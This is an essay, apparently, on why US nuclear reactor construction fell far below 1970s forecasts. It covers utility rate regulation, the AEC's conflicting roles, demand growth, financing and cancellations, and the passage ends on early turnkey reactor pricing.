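# Nuclear power's stalled growth and what it says about AI: the failed reactor forecasts, regulation and public fear

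## Reactors, utilities and regulators in the United States

Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the United States agency that both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, expected the country to have the generating capacity of roughly a thousand large reactors by 2000. About a hundred reactors were running that year. People who argue about artificial intelligence cite the shortfall as a warning against heavy regulation, as proof that a society can hold back a powerful technology, or as a model for licensing. How sound these arguments are depends on why so few reactors were built.

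### What a reactor does and what it costs

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from steam, much as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms in the reactor's core. The splitting atoms also release neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction. Water flowing through the core carries away the heat, which is used to make steam that turns a turbine. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water rather than "heavy" water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core. A pressurised-water reactor keeps it liquid under high pressure and passes its heat to a second circuit, where the steam forms. These two designs became dominant in the United States out of at least 19 candidates, according to Gielecki and Hewlett in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the government's Energy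 Information Administration. They give the navy much of the credit, because federal money had already developed light-water reactors for submarines, so manufacturers could scale these up to commercial size first.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments in it continue to decay. If the cooling water escapes and nothing replaces it, the core can melt. Reactors therefore have emergency cooling systems with duplicate equipment. They also have a containment building, a large and often domed structure around the reactor, to keep radioactive material in if everything else fails.

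A nuclear plant is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a study for Congress, fuel cost about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour over a plant's life, and operation and maintenance cost about the same. For a hypothetical $2 billion plant entering service in 1982, the capital charge was nine cents per kilowatt-hour in the first year. So the owner has spent most of the cost of nuclear electricity before selling any. The Congressional Research Service (1984) described utilities spending more than a billion dollars per plant over 8 to 14 years. If demand is then lower than expected, running the plant less saves almost nothing, whereas the owner of an oil or gas plant can buy less fuel.

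Long construction also makes costs hard to compare. Analysts often quote the overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction, as if the plant were built in one night. The final bill can be more than three times as high even if the design never changes. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated the bill for a plant that takes 12 years to build while general prices rise 7 percent a year, the prices of nuclear labour and components rise 2 percentage points faster, and the interest rate is 12 percent. Added up in the dollars of each year, the bill comes to 3.33 times the overnight cost. About two-thirds of the increase is general inflation. Without that inflation, the plant costs 48 percent more than its overnight cost, or 30 percent more if construction takes eight years.

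Forecasters worked in gigawatts (GW). People translate a thousand gigawatts into a thousand reactors because one large reactor produces about one gigawatt, but reactors vary considerably in size. Oyster Creek in New Jersey, which a utility ordered in 1963, had a capacity of about half a gigawatt, while the typical large plant of the early 1980s had 1.1 to 1.3 GW. A thousand gigawatts would take roughly 770 to 910 reactors of the later type. The 109 reactors that Gielecki and Hewlett counted for 1993 had a total capacity of about 99 GW, or 0.9 GW each on average.

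The electricity a plant generates depends on both its capacity and its capacity factor, which is its output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. At full power, 99 GW of capacity would generate about 867 billion kilowatt-hours a year. American reactors generated 610 billion in 1993, a capacity factor of about 70 percent. That was high by historical standards. Gielecki and Hewlett report that the average passed 60 percent only twice between 1973 and 1987. The capital charge is the same whether or not a plant runs, so a plant at 55 percent has to recover about a quarter more capital cost from each kilowatt-hour than a plant at 70 percent.

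### How utilities earned their money

In most markets a product this front-loaded would frighten buyers. American electric utilities were not in most markets. A private utility held a monopoly in its territory, and in exchange a state commission set its prices. The commission allowed revenue according to a formula:

allowed revenue = (permitted rate of return × rate base) + depreciation + operating expenses

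The rate base is the value of the plant in service, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. If a plant costs $1 billion and wears out over 30 years, and the commission permits a 12 percent return, customers pay investors a $120 million return in the first year and $33 million in depreciation, on top of fuel and wages. If the same plant costs $2 billion, the depreciation doubles and so does the return, to $240 million. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Bluefield* in 1923 and *Hope* in 1944, entitled a utility to rates that covered its legitimate expenses, kept it financially sound and gave it a return comparable to that of companies with similar risks.

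As long as commissions approved the costs, a utility had much less reason than an ordinary company to abandon an expensive plant. It had no competitor to undercut it, and Gielecki and Hewlett wrote that it was "virtually assured" of recovering construction costs through higher rates. This arrangement worked well in the years before the reactor boom. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in 1962 commissions allowed utilities an average return on equity of 11.1 percent, and the utilities earned slightly more.

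Some critics make a stronger claim, that the formula pushed utilities towards nuclear power because it was capital-heavy. The Cato Institute's *Can Nuclear Power Compete* argues this. If the permitted return exceeds what a utility pays for its capital, every extra dollar of plant is profitable. The evidence for the 1970s is against the claim. Rothwell (1985), in *Comparing Models of Electric Utility Behavior*, tested whether the goal of more profit, more revenue, lower costs or lower bills best explained utilities' choices between nuclear and coal units from 1970 to 1977. Profit explained them best, but the gap between the permitted return and the cost of capital, which should have mattered if the critics were right, had no detectable effect on which technology utilities chose. The test does not cover whether utilities fought hard enough over costs once building had begun, and there the weaker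 claim about blunted resistance still seems plausible.

By then the bargain was weakening. Commissions commonly kept a plant out of the rate base until it entered service, so during construction a utility had large interest bills and no revenue from the plant to pay them. It recorded the financing cost as income to be collected later and added it to the cost of the plant. By 1981 this noncash income made up almost half of the industry's return on equity. Inflation also reduced utilities' returns, because commissions often set rates from the previous year's costs. From 1973 to 1981 commissions allowed an average return of 13.3 percent, but utilities earned 10.9 percent.

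When the plants were finished, their costs reached customers' bills all at once. A hypothetical $2 billion nuclear plant that replaces an old oil-fired one saves $263 million in fuel in its first year but adds $471 million in capital charges. If fuel prices rise 9 percent a year, the annual saving overtakes the annual charge in the fifth year, and customers come out well ahead over 30 years, but few politicians could wait that long. A large new plant could raise a small utility's rates by 20 to 30 percent in one year. The Indiana commission devised a gradual increase to pay for the Marble Hill plant, but the state legislature blocked it.

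In the 1980s commissions began holding "prudence" hearings on whether utilities had spent money sensibly. They refused outright to pass imprudent costs on to customers, which left shareholders to bear them. *Prudence issues affecting the US Electric Utility Industry*, a technical report from the period, says these refusals discouraged orders for large new plants, both coal and nuclear. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that states had broad leeway in setting rates, provided that a utility still earned a reasonable return on its investments as a whole. The opposite ruling could have made consumers pay in full for billions of dollars of abandoned or troubled nuclear plants (Los Angeles Times, 1989). But utilities had placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978, and they never completed a plant ordered after 1973. Orders had therefore stopped before the refusals began, though the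 refusals probably helped keep them from resuming.

### Promoter and regulator

The federal government licensed the building and running of reactors, and at first it also supplied them, while state commissions decided who paid. A 1946 law gave the federal government a near-monopoly on atomic technology and put the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. Congress opened the field to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, stress the fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and the wish to show that the atom had uses besides bombs. A shortage of electricity had little to do with the decision. The act left the AEC responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards.

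The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was part government and part private. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took the reactor from a cancelled aircraft-carrier project, had Westinghouse redesign it for a power station, and kept ownership of it. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the Duquesne Light Company offered to provide the site and the turbine plant, contribute to the cost of the reactor, and pay a good price for the power. The AEC found these terms almost too good to believe. Shippingport reached full power in December 1957, though everyone involved knew that it could not compete with coal. The AEC wanted private owners for the next plants, and offered them free use of government fuel for seven years and help with research. According to Holl and colleagues, such help gave the AEC more say in how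 the technology developed, but also made each project more like a government plant.

A private owner needed a construction permit and then an operating licence from the AEC. The utility first submitted a safety analysis. If the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and operate the plant at that site without undue risk to the public, it issued a construction permit, even if the design was unfinished. When the plant was complete, the AEC checked it against the safety requirements and issued an operating licence. The staff had little experience of power reactors, so they judged each application separately. The procedure let construction start while engineers were still working on open safety questions, and AEC officials admitted that the wisdom of this was debatable. The second decision also came at a bad time for the owner, who had by then spent nearly all the money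 and, under the usual state rules, could not begin to recover it until the plant was in service.

An early case showed how the AEC's jobs could conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor far more complex than the light-water type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. In June, with the application still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved the permit in August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay "a very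 important program". The AEC declined to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report.

Congress responded with a bill that the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but far less than a bad accident might cost. General Electric warned that without government cover it would stop work on a plant it was building near Chicago. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of federal cover and capped the industry's liability. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure without any calculation, because he did not want to give the industry unlimited cover. He also attached reforms that the AEC disliked but accepted to get the rest of the bill. These reforms made the expert committee a permanent legal body, made its reports on licensing cases public, and required a public hearing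 on every reactor application, where opponents later contested plants.

Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians on the staff of the AEC's successor, credit the agency's staff with imposing requirements over the industry's protests and its officials with never promising that accidents were impossible. But the AEC gave priority to getting reactors built. It assumed it could settle safety questions later, as matters of judgement, but could not assume that anyone would build reactors. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". This priority hurt the AEC after small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. The tests were crude and the AEC had reasonable grounds to doubt that they applied to real plants, but it tried to keep the results even from the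 congressional committee that oversaw it. When the news came out, critics had good evidence for saying that the AEC was putting promotion ahead of regulation.

James Schlesinger, who became chairman of the AEC in 1971, told the industry that the agency would no longer fight its battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". Critics were not satisfied, and one compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard a henhouse. People who wanted more reactors finally brought about the AEC's breakup. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. It abolished the AEC and divided its work (Department of Energy, 2025) between a research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened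 in January 1975 and inherited the AEC's licensing procedures and unresolved safety disputes. It still listened to the industry, but unlike the AEC, it had no duty to see that utilities built reactors.

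## What the Atomic Energy Commission forecast and what was built

In 1962 the AEC expected the United States to have 5 GW of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 GW by 1980, according to a history of the agency by Alice Buck. Utilities then began buying reactors in large numbers, and the AEC repeatedly raised its forecast for 1980. Late in 1967 the magazine Resources listed the revisions: 60 to 90 GW in 1964, 80 to 110 GW in 1966, and 120 to 170 GW in May 1967, with about 150 GW as the most likely figure. The magazine noted that the top of each range tended to become the low end of the next.

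The AEC's forecasts stopped rising around 1970. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists one figure per forecast, apparently the midpoint where the AEC gave a range. Its forecasts of 1980 capacity peak at 151 GW in 1971, then fall to 132 GW in 1972 and 102 GW in 1974. The first cut came before the 1973 oil embargo, and the second came while competing fuels were rapidly getting more expensive, which should have helped nuclear power.

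By then the AEC was also publishing forecasts for 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett cite a 1972 forecast of 825 to 1,500 GW. In *Uranium Enrichment Services Criteria*, a statement to Congress in March 1973, AEC commissioner Clarence Larson (1973) forecast 1,200 GW. That was more than 80 times the nuclear capacity then operating and 60 percent of the country's expected total generating capacity. The next day the New York Times reported that the AEC had lowered its estimate and now expected 55.8 percent of electricity to be nuclear by 2000. Goodman and Krymm give the AEC's 1974 range as 850 to 1,400 GW.

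The agencies that followed the AEC cut the forecasts faster than it had. *Expansion Potential for Existing Nuclear Power Station Sites* (Cope and Bauman, 1977) reports that the low-case forecast for 2000 fell from the AEC's 850 GW to 625 GW in a 1975 update by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had inherited the AEC's research. A later ERDA estimate ran from 380 to 620 GW. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1979), which audits federal programmes for Congress, arrived at 340 GW based on existing orders and government expectations from just before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979.

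| Issued | Forecaster | Target year | Forecast | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | AEC | 1980 | 40 GW | 0.8 |
| 1964 | AEC | 1980 | 60–90 GW | 1.2–1.7 |
| 1966 | AEC | 1980 | 80–110 GW | 1.5–2.1 |
| 1967 | AEC | 1980 | 120–170 GW | 2.3–3.3 |
| 1971 | probably AEC | 1980 | 151 GW | 2.9 |
| 1972 | probably AEC | 1980 | 132 GW | 2.5 |
| 1974 | AEC | 1980 | 85–112 GW | 1.6–2.2 |
| 1972 | AEC | 2000 | 825–1,500 GW | 8.4–15.3 |
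| 1973 | AEC | 2000 | 1,200 GW | 12.2 |
| 1973 | AEC | 2000 | 55.8% of electricity | 2.8 |
| 1974 | AEC | 2000 | 850–1,400 GW | 8.7–14.3 |
| 1975 | ERDA | 2000 | 625 GW (low case) | 6.4 |
| by 1977 | ERDA | 2000 | 380–620 GW | 3.9–6.3 |
| early 1979 | government expectations | 2000 | 340 GW | 3.5 |

These ratios use 51.8 GW as the outcome for 1980, which is GAO's total for the 70 reactors in commercial operation on 1 January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident that March permanently disabled one of them and held up new ones for about a year, so the 1980 total cannot have been very different. The ratios use 98 GW from 104 reactors as the outcome for 2000. *Nuclear Power Development*, a 2004 textbook chapter, gives those figures for the end of 2003 and reports that capacity had changed little since 1990.

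### How the errors grew

The AEC's forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 got worse for most of a decade, although forecasts usually improve as the target date gets closer. Capacity passed the 1962 forecast more than a year early and was 30 percent above it in 1980. The 1971 forecast was almost three times the actual capacity.

The AEC's error grew as orders boomed. At first, orders were a decent guide to what would be built. Resources added up every American nuclear plant that was running, under construction, ordered or merely announced on 31 October 1967, and got 87 plants with about 58 GW. That is within 13 percent of the capacity operating at the start of 1979. The match is partly luck, because the 1979 fleet must have included plants that utilities ordered after 1967. Still, this simple count came much closer than the AEC's May 1967 forecast. The AEC seems to have assumed that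 orders would keep arriving at the pace of the boom.

The AEC's forecasts for 2000 were too high by a factor of roughly 8 to 15. Officials had cut the forecast from Larson's 1,200 GW in March 1973 to 340 GW by early 1979, before the accident at Three Mile Island. That cut of 860 GW was 78 percent of the eventual shortfall of about 1,100 GW. The accident can't explain the earlier cuts, though it may well explain why the remaining expectations failed.

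The AEC did better on nuclear power's share of electricity. Nuclear plants supplied about 20 percent around 2000, so the forecast of 55.8 percent was too high by a factor of 2.8, compared with a factor of 12 for capacity. One reason is that national capacity from all sources never reached the 2,000 GW that Larson's numbers imply. The other is that reactors' average capacity factor rose sharply, reaching 90 percent in 2002, so each gigawatt yielded more electricity.

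An agency with a duty to promote nuclear power had an obvious motive to publish large numbers, but forecasters with different motives made similar mistakes. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, compared nuclear forecasts by government agencies, companies and foundations, and found the spread too wide to extract a consensus. Converted to kilowatt-hours at Lane's rate, the forecasts for 2000 range from about 290 billion, in a Ford Foundation scenario built around conservation, to about 9,000 billion, from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. Reactors generated 772 billion in 2002. Only the Ford Foundation's two lowest cases, at roughly 290 and 1,050 billion, were anywhere near that. The Council on Environmental Quality, which was not a reactor lobby, expected over 3,000 billion, and Lane's own forecast was 4,160 billion.

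Global forecasts were also too high. Goodman and Krymm's reference case was 3,600 GW worldwide by 2000, but the world had only a tenth of that, 360 GW, in November 2003. International forecasters may have copied American methods, so this isn't independent evidence about what went wrong. But an explanation based only on American regulation or public opinion would leave many of the missing reactors unexplained.

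### Where the "1,000 reactors" came from

Popular accounts often turn these forecasts into a plan that the record does not support. *The True Story of Nixon's Nucleargate*, a promotional web article, says President Nixon's Project Independence of 1973 called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Other versions put the plan in the 1960s.

The 1960s version probably goes back to *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), the Atomic Energy Commission's report to President Kennedy. Kennedy had asked for "a new and hard look at the role of nuclear power", and the covering letter presents the report as a study of that role and of where research should go next. According to Holl and colleagues, the report said nuclear plants could generate as much as two-thirds of the nation's electricity in 2000, which the AEC itself called optimistic. The ambition does date from 1962, because the grid was doubling in under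 ten years and that share would have required hundreds of large reactors.

The building programme in the same report was much smaller by comparison, at a minimum of 16 reactors over 12 years. The AEC hoped to pay for three breeders, which make more fuel than they use, and three "advanced converters", which use fuel more efficiently than light-water reactors. It also expected to share the cost of at least ten full-size converters with industry. Kennedy did not endorse the programme, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, objected that the report ignored the rest of the country's energy supply. The converter programme produced one plant, at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado.

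In 1967 the AEC issued a supplement to the report, which Buck writes doubled the earlier predictions of nuclear capacity. Holl and colleagues add that the AEC had by then slightly lowered its estimate of total electricity demand, so it expected reactors to supply a larger share of a slightly smaller total. They found no new policy in the supplement, and neither history reports a capacity figure for 2000 from it.

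Nixon announced Project Independence in November 1973, weeks after the Arab oil embargo began. He wanted the country to be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. The Federal Energy Administration published a study under the same name a year later. Lane's comparison includes the study's business-as-usual case, with figures for nuclear output in 1980 and 1985 but not in 2000. The popular story most likely arose because people combined Nixon's announcement with the AEC's forecasts from the same period.

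Those forecasts include figures of about a thousand reactors, which date from 1972 to 1974, a little later than the "around 1970" of most retellings. Larson's 1,200 GW equals a thousand reactors of 1.2 GW each, the size of a typical large plant. The AEC issued its numbers in documents such as *Forecast of growth of nuclear power* (1971) and *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), the second of which came from an office called the Forecasting Branch. Individual utilities ordered the power stations, and the Forecasting Branch had no authority to do so.

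Larson used his forecast, which was too high by a factor of 12, to justify new contract terms for enrichment, the process that raises the proportion of easily split uranium in reactor fuel. He told Congress that meeting American and foreign demand might take as many as eleven new enrichment plants by 2000, at up to $1.5 billion each. The AEC wanted private companies to build all of them. To make that possible, it proposed that utilities commit to contracts years ahead, with down payments and penalties for pulling out.

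### Orders and cancellations

Utilities ordered 14 power reactors between 1953 and 1960, most of them small, and only five more before 1965. One of the five was Oyster Creek, which General Electric sold in 1963 as a turnkey plant, delivered ready to run for a fixed price adjustable only for inflation. Utilities soon bought eight more plants on such terms. In the NER Washington Forum's 1967 broadcast *Atomic Energy Commission Chairman Glenn T. Seaborg*, Seaborg put firm reactor commitments at 2 GW for 1963 and 1964 together, 5 GW for 1965, and nearly 20 GW for 1966.

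In the first nine months of 1966, nuclear plants made up about half of the new steam-driven capacity that utilities announced, compared with a quarter in 1965. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility close to major coalfields, ordered two large reactors. A review of that year in Resources called the surge remarkable because it rested on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness". The engineering was also undemonstrated at the scale utilities wanted. In 1967 they were ordering reactors of 0.8 to 1.1 GW, while the newest demonstration plants had less than 0.6 GW and the 16 plants then operable averaged 0.175 GW.

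Reactor orders fell in 1969 and then rose higher than before. Utilities ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974, including 35 in 1972, which Larson valued at $16 billion. As late as the first quarter of 1974, they announced plans for 15 more units, up from nine in the same quarter of 1973. At the end of 1974, about 55 reactors were running, with a capacity of almost 32 GW. Including reactors under construction or on order, Buck counts 233 units with 232 GW. A forecast of 850 GW for 2000 looked less foolish then than it does now, because the industry had already built or ordered more than a quarter of that capacity with 25 years to go.

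But a count of commitments, which had worked well in 1967, was now badly misleading. Utilities ordered 13 reactors from 1975 to 1978, a tenth of the number in the previous four years, and then none for the rest of the century. Growth in electricity use had dropped sharply, and utilities had far more capacity on order than they could sell. They began cancelling orders in 1974 and continued for about ten years, eventually cancelling every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

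*Nuclear Power Development* reports that of the 259 reactors utilities ordered from 1953 onwards, 132 went into operation and 124 were cancelled before they could. Construction stopped on the other three without a formal cancellation. The AEC and its successor issued construction permits for 177 of the 259. If all the completed and suspended reactors had permits, about 42 of the cancelled ones did too. The other 82 or so, roughly two-thirds of the cancelled reactors, never got past planning, but the remaining third includes some very expensive half-built plants.

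The plants that were not cancelled took a long time to complete. Fifty-one reactors entered commercial operation after the start of 1979, the last in 1996, so capacity nearly doubled after orders had stopped. The number of operable units peaked at 111 in 1991, then fell slightly as owners closed some of the older, smaller ones.

In its 1979 study, GAO also estimated what would happen if the government immediately stopped issuing construction permits but let utilities finish every plant that already had one. Unlike the 340 GW case, this one had capacity reaching only 152 GW by the early 1990s. In a harsher case, where only plants more than three-quarters complete could open, capacity would peak at 64 GW. The government imposed neither ban, but the country ended up with about 98 GW, a third less than GAO had expected with no new permits.

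## The assumptions about electricity demand and reactor prices

Anyone forecasting nuclear capacity had to forecast several other things first. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, a companion to his electricity forecast, describes the usual procedure. Forecasters estimated how much electricity the country would use and how much generating capacity that would take. They subtracted the plants that utilities already had or had ordered, and then decided how much of the remainder would be nuclear. A gigawatt of capacity running at full power all year makes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the calculation comes down to this:

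nuclear capacity in GW = (electricity demand in billion kilowatt-hours × nuclear share) ÷ (8.76 × capacity factor)

If electricity demand is half the forecast, the country needs half as many reactors. It also needs fewer if each one runs more of the time than expected.

### Seven percent a year

American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year for so long that the industry largely took this growth for granted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey-1975* (1976), production had doubled in almost every decade since 1900. Electricity had been getting cheaper relative to other goods for 20 years, and customers kept finding new uses for it, such as air conditioning. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* reports that most utilities in the early 1970s extended the trend line, ignoring both the economy and customers' response to prices.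 More elaborate methods often also relied on extrapolation. Lane notes that experts polled for a "consensus" had presumably extrapolated too, and that economic models needed a forecast of national income, which someone had to extrapolate.

At 7 percent a year, electricity demand would have grown to about 6.2 times its 1973 level by 2000 (1.07 to the power of 27), but it only roughly doubled. Lane puts utilities' output in 1975 at 1,901 billion kilowatt-hours, and output had barely changed since 1973. In 2002, reactors generated 772 billion kilowatt-hours, about 20 percent of a total of about 3,900 billion. Output therefore grew by around 2.7 percent a year from 1975 to 2002.

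Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil embargo of October 1973. Peak summer demand rose 8.8 percent from 1972 to 1973 but 0.6 percent from 1973 to 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Electricity prices rose by 35 percent, and the country went into recession. Electricity use had recovered somewhat by late 1974, but weekly output in the first nine months of 1975 was little higher than in either of the two previous years.

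At the time it was reasonable to think this was a pause. Higher prices would make people save electricity, but scarce oil and gas might also lead them to use more of it for heating buildings and running factories. In February 1974 a committee advising the Federal Power Commission, which regulated wholesale electricity, thought the second effect would be larger and the oil shock would therefore increase demand for reactors. Its most likely case implied 1,520 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, against 982 GW if oil and gas had stayed cheap and plentiful. Two years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still considered 7,000 billion kilowatt-hours a "representative" forecast for 2000, and thought the Ford Foundation's low-growth scenarios unlikely.

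Electricity demand grew an average of 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Utilities lowered their forecasts every year from 1974, and by 1983 they expected growth of 2.9 percent a year over the next decade. Electricity use had grown about twice as fast as the economy in the 1960s, but it grew at about the same rate as the economy in the 1970s. After a long fall, electricity prices rose about 4 percent a year faster than inflation from 1970 to 1982.

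### Splitting the shortfall

Larson's forecast of 1,200 GW included a figure for total generating capacity but none for electricity use. A later AEC document, *Nuclear Power Growth 1974–2000* (February 1974), contained four cases, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports the electricity demand behind the lowest, Case A. That case combined 850 GW of reactors with demand of about 7,000 billion kilowatt-hours. Although the AEC had assumed slower economic growth and a maximum effort to save energy, this demand still implies growth of about 5 percent a year.

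Running at full power all year, 850 GW of reactors would make 7,446 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the country's total forecast electricity use. The nuclear share in Case A must therefore have been slightly higher than the capacity factor, though the summary includes neither figure. According to Lane, the two lower cases in ERDA's 1975 update used capacity factors that rose to 67 percent and then settled at 65.5 percent. At 65.5 percent, Case A needs a nuclear share of about 70 percent. Lane's own forecast had a similarly high share, with reactors making 4,160 of 6,200 billion kilowatt-hours, or 67 percent.

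Case B also had 1,200 GW, the same as Larson's figure, and assumed that electricity would keep gaining on other forms of energy as it had in the past. If its nuclear share and capacity factor were the same as in Case A, demand was about 9,900 billion kilowatt-hours, which requires growth of 6.3 percent a year. The last column of the table keeps the 1,200 GW but uses the full 7 percent growth and the 55.8 percent nuclear share that the New York Times reported in 1973, which imply a capacity factor of about 63 percent. The outcome in each column is 98 GW of reactors with a capacity factor of 90 percent, supplying 20 percent of 3,900 billion kilowatt-hours.

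| How many times too high the forecast was because of | Case A (850 GW) | Case B (1,200 GW) | 7% growth, 55.8% share (1,200 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Nuclear share | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Capacity factor | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All three multiplied | 8.7 | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The columns multiply only approximately because of rounding. Demand accounts for a large part of the error whichever inputs one trusts. Measured by logarithms, because the factors multiply, demand accounts for 27 to 44 percent of the error and the nuclear share for 41 to 58 percent.

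Cost, regulation and fear can explain only the part of the forecast error due to the nuclear share, because they affect whether a utility builds a reactor or a coal plant and whether it finishes the reactor. They don't explain why Americans used so much less electricity than expected, and the improvement in capacity factors helped the industry. These parts overlap somewhat, because expensive reactors raised electricity prices and so reduced demand. But demand had already stalled by the end of 1974, when reactors were only about 6 percent of generating capacity.

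If nuclear power had won its 55.8 percent share, with demand and capacity factors as they actually turned out, the country would have needed about 276 GW of reactors. It had 98 GW, so the lost share accounts for about 180 GW of the 1,100 GW shortfall.

Even 276 GW is probably too high. Power stations last for decades, so a new technology gains share mainly when the system grows. If demand had grown sixfold, additional plants would have supplied more than four-fifths of the electricity in 2000, and reactors could have reached 55.8 percent by taking about two-thirds of the growth. With demand only doubling, two-thirds of the growth would have given them about 36 percent of the total, which would require roughly 180 GW. This estimate ignores the replacement of worn-out plants, so the true figure is somewhat higher. On these assumptions, slow demand growth hurt nuclear power both by shrinking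 the market and by leaving more of it to existing plants.

The expected nuclear share also depended on other fuels running out. Lane assumed that utilities would phase out oil and gas in steam plants by 2000. The blog post *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) quotes a nuclear executive who said in 1970 that gas would become "absolutely unavailable in the long term". Gas didn't run out, and gas-fired plants are cheap to build. So gas would have taken some of the share forecast for nuclear even if reactors had cost what their buyers expected.

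### Surplus plants and weak finances

An error in the expected growth rate of demand matters more the longer a plant takes to build. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, utilities could for many years plan and build a large plant in four years or less, but by the mid-1970s a nuclear plant took about ten. If a utility expects demand to grow 7.1 percent a year and it grows 2.6 percent, the forecast is 19 percent too high after four years and 54 percent too high after ten. Utilities had also been able to correct a mistake by delaying the next plant, but now they had several expensive plants under way before they discovered it.

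Utilities made their highest forecasts of generating capacity in 1972. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, they overestimated construction by 25 percent in the second half of the 1970s and by 60 percent in the first half of the 1980s. These figures cover all power stations, not just reactors, though utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units between 1972 and 1983.

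Even after the cancellations, total capacity grew by almost 50 percent from 1973 to 1982, while demand grew 2.6 percent a year, or only about a quarter in total. Utilities keep some capacity above peak demand in case plants fail, and most aimed for a margin of 20 to 25 percent. The average margin was about 21 percent in 1973, peaked at about 37 percent, and was still 33 percent in 1982. When the margin was at its highest, roughly an eighth of the country's capacity was more than a 20 percent margin required, and few utilities with that much surplus needed a new plant of any kind.

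Many utilities also could not easily have paid for a new plant. At the start of the 1970s almost 80 percent of utilities had one of the two highest bond ratings, so they could borrow cheaply, and their shares sold for well above book value, the value of the company's assets in its accounts. By 1981 no utility had the top rating, fewer than a quarter had the second, and the average share sold for 70 percent of book value. Meanwhile the money the industry needed for new plants rose from about $10 billion in 1970 to over $28 billion in 1982, and more than two-thirds of it had to come from outside investors.

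Selling new shares below book value hurts existing shareholders. Suppose a utility has 10 million shares with a book value of $10 each, and raises $35 million by selling 5 million more at $7. Book value falls to $9 a share, and the profit commissions allow on each old share also falls by a tenth. Managers who went ahead with a large plant were asking their shareholders to accept this loss before the plant earned anything.

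Rising interest rates made things worse, especially for reactors, because so much of a reactor's cost comes before it opens. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, report that the yield on top-rated corporate bonds rose from 5.5 percent in 1967 to 8.8 percent in 1975. Interest grew from about 17 percent of a nuclear plant's cost to nearly 30 percent, which they attribute to longer construction times. On 1 March 1973, months before the embargo, a Georgia utility postponed two reactors because its regulators had refused to let it raise electricity prices, not because of safety regulation.

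The trade magazine Electrical World estimated that 36 percent of the nuclear units under construction were delayed in 1974. A few had problems on site, but in most cases the utility had ordered the delay, by two years on average. Some utilities were building slowly because they didn't need the electricity yet or couldn't afford to go faster, so long construction times aren't necessarily evidence of overregulation.

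France is a useful second case because a single state-owned utility built its reactors and faced far fewer obstacles. transhumanist_atom_understander argues that the French stopped building because they weren't fully using the reactors they already had. According to a company history cited in the post, French reactors ran at an average of 61 percent of full capacity in 1988.

That number doesn't prove a surplus by itself, since American reactors had similar averages at the time, largely because of breakdowns. But France got most of its electricity from reactors, and demand varies with the hour and the season. In the United States in the mid-1970s, average demand was about 62 percent of the peak. Even reliable reactors would have been partly idle much of the time in a country that had no other source of electricity. So the French figure is consistent with a programme that had reached the limits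 of its market, though it doesn't show how much of the idle capacity was a planning mistake. France could sell some of the excess abroad, but any additional reactors would have been used even less.

### Reactors sold at a loss

Forecasters expected reactors to take most of the growing market because reactors looked cheap. They looked cheap largely because of the fixed-price turnkey contracts, under which the manufacturer paid for any overrun. In early 1963 the best offer to a utility was about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, after a government subsidy, while coal plants cost $110 to $160. That December General Electric agreed to build Oyster Creek for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy. Nuclear fuel cost less than coal, so Oyster Creek was the first reactor to beat a coal plant on price alone.

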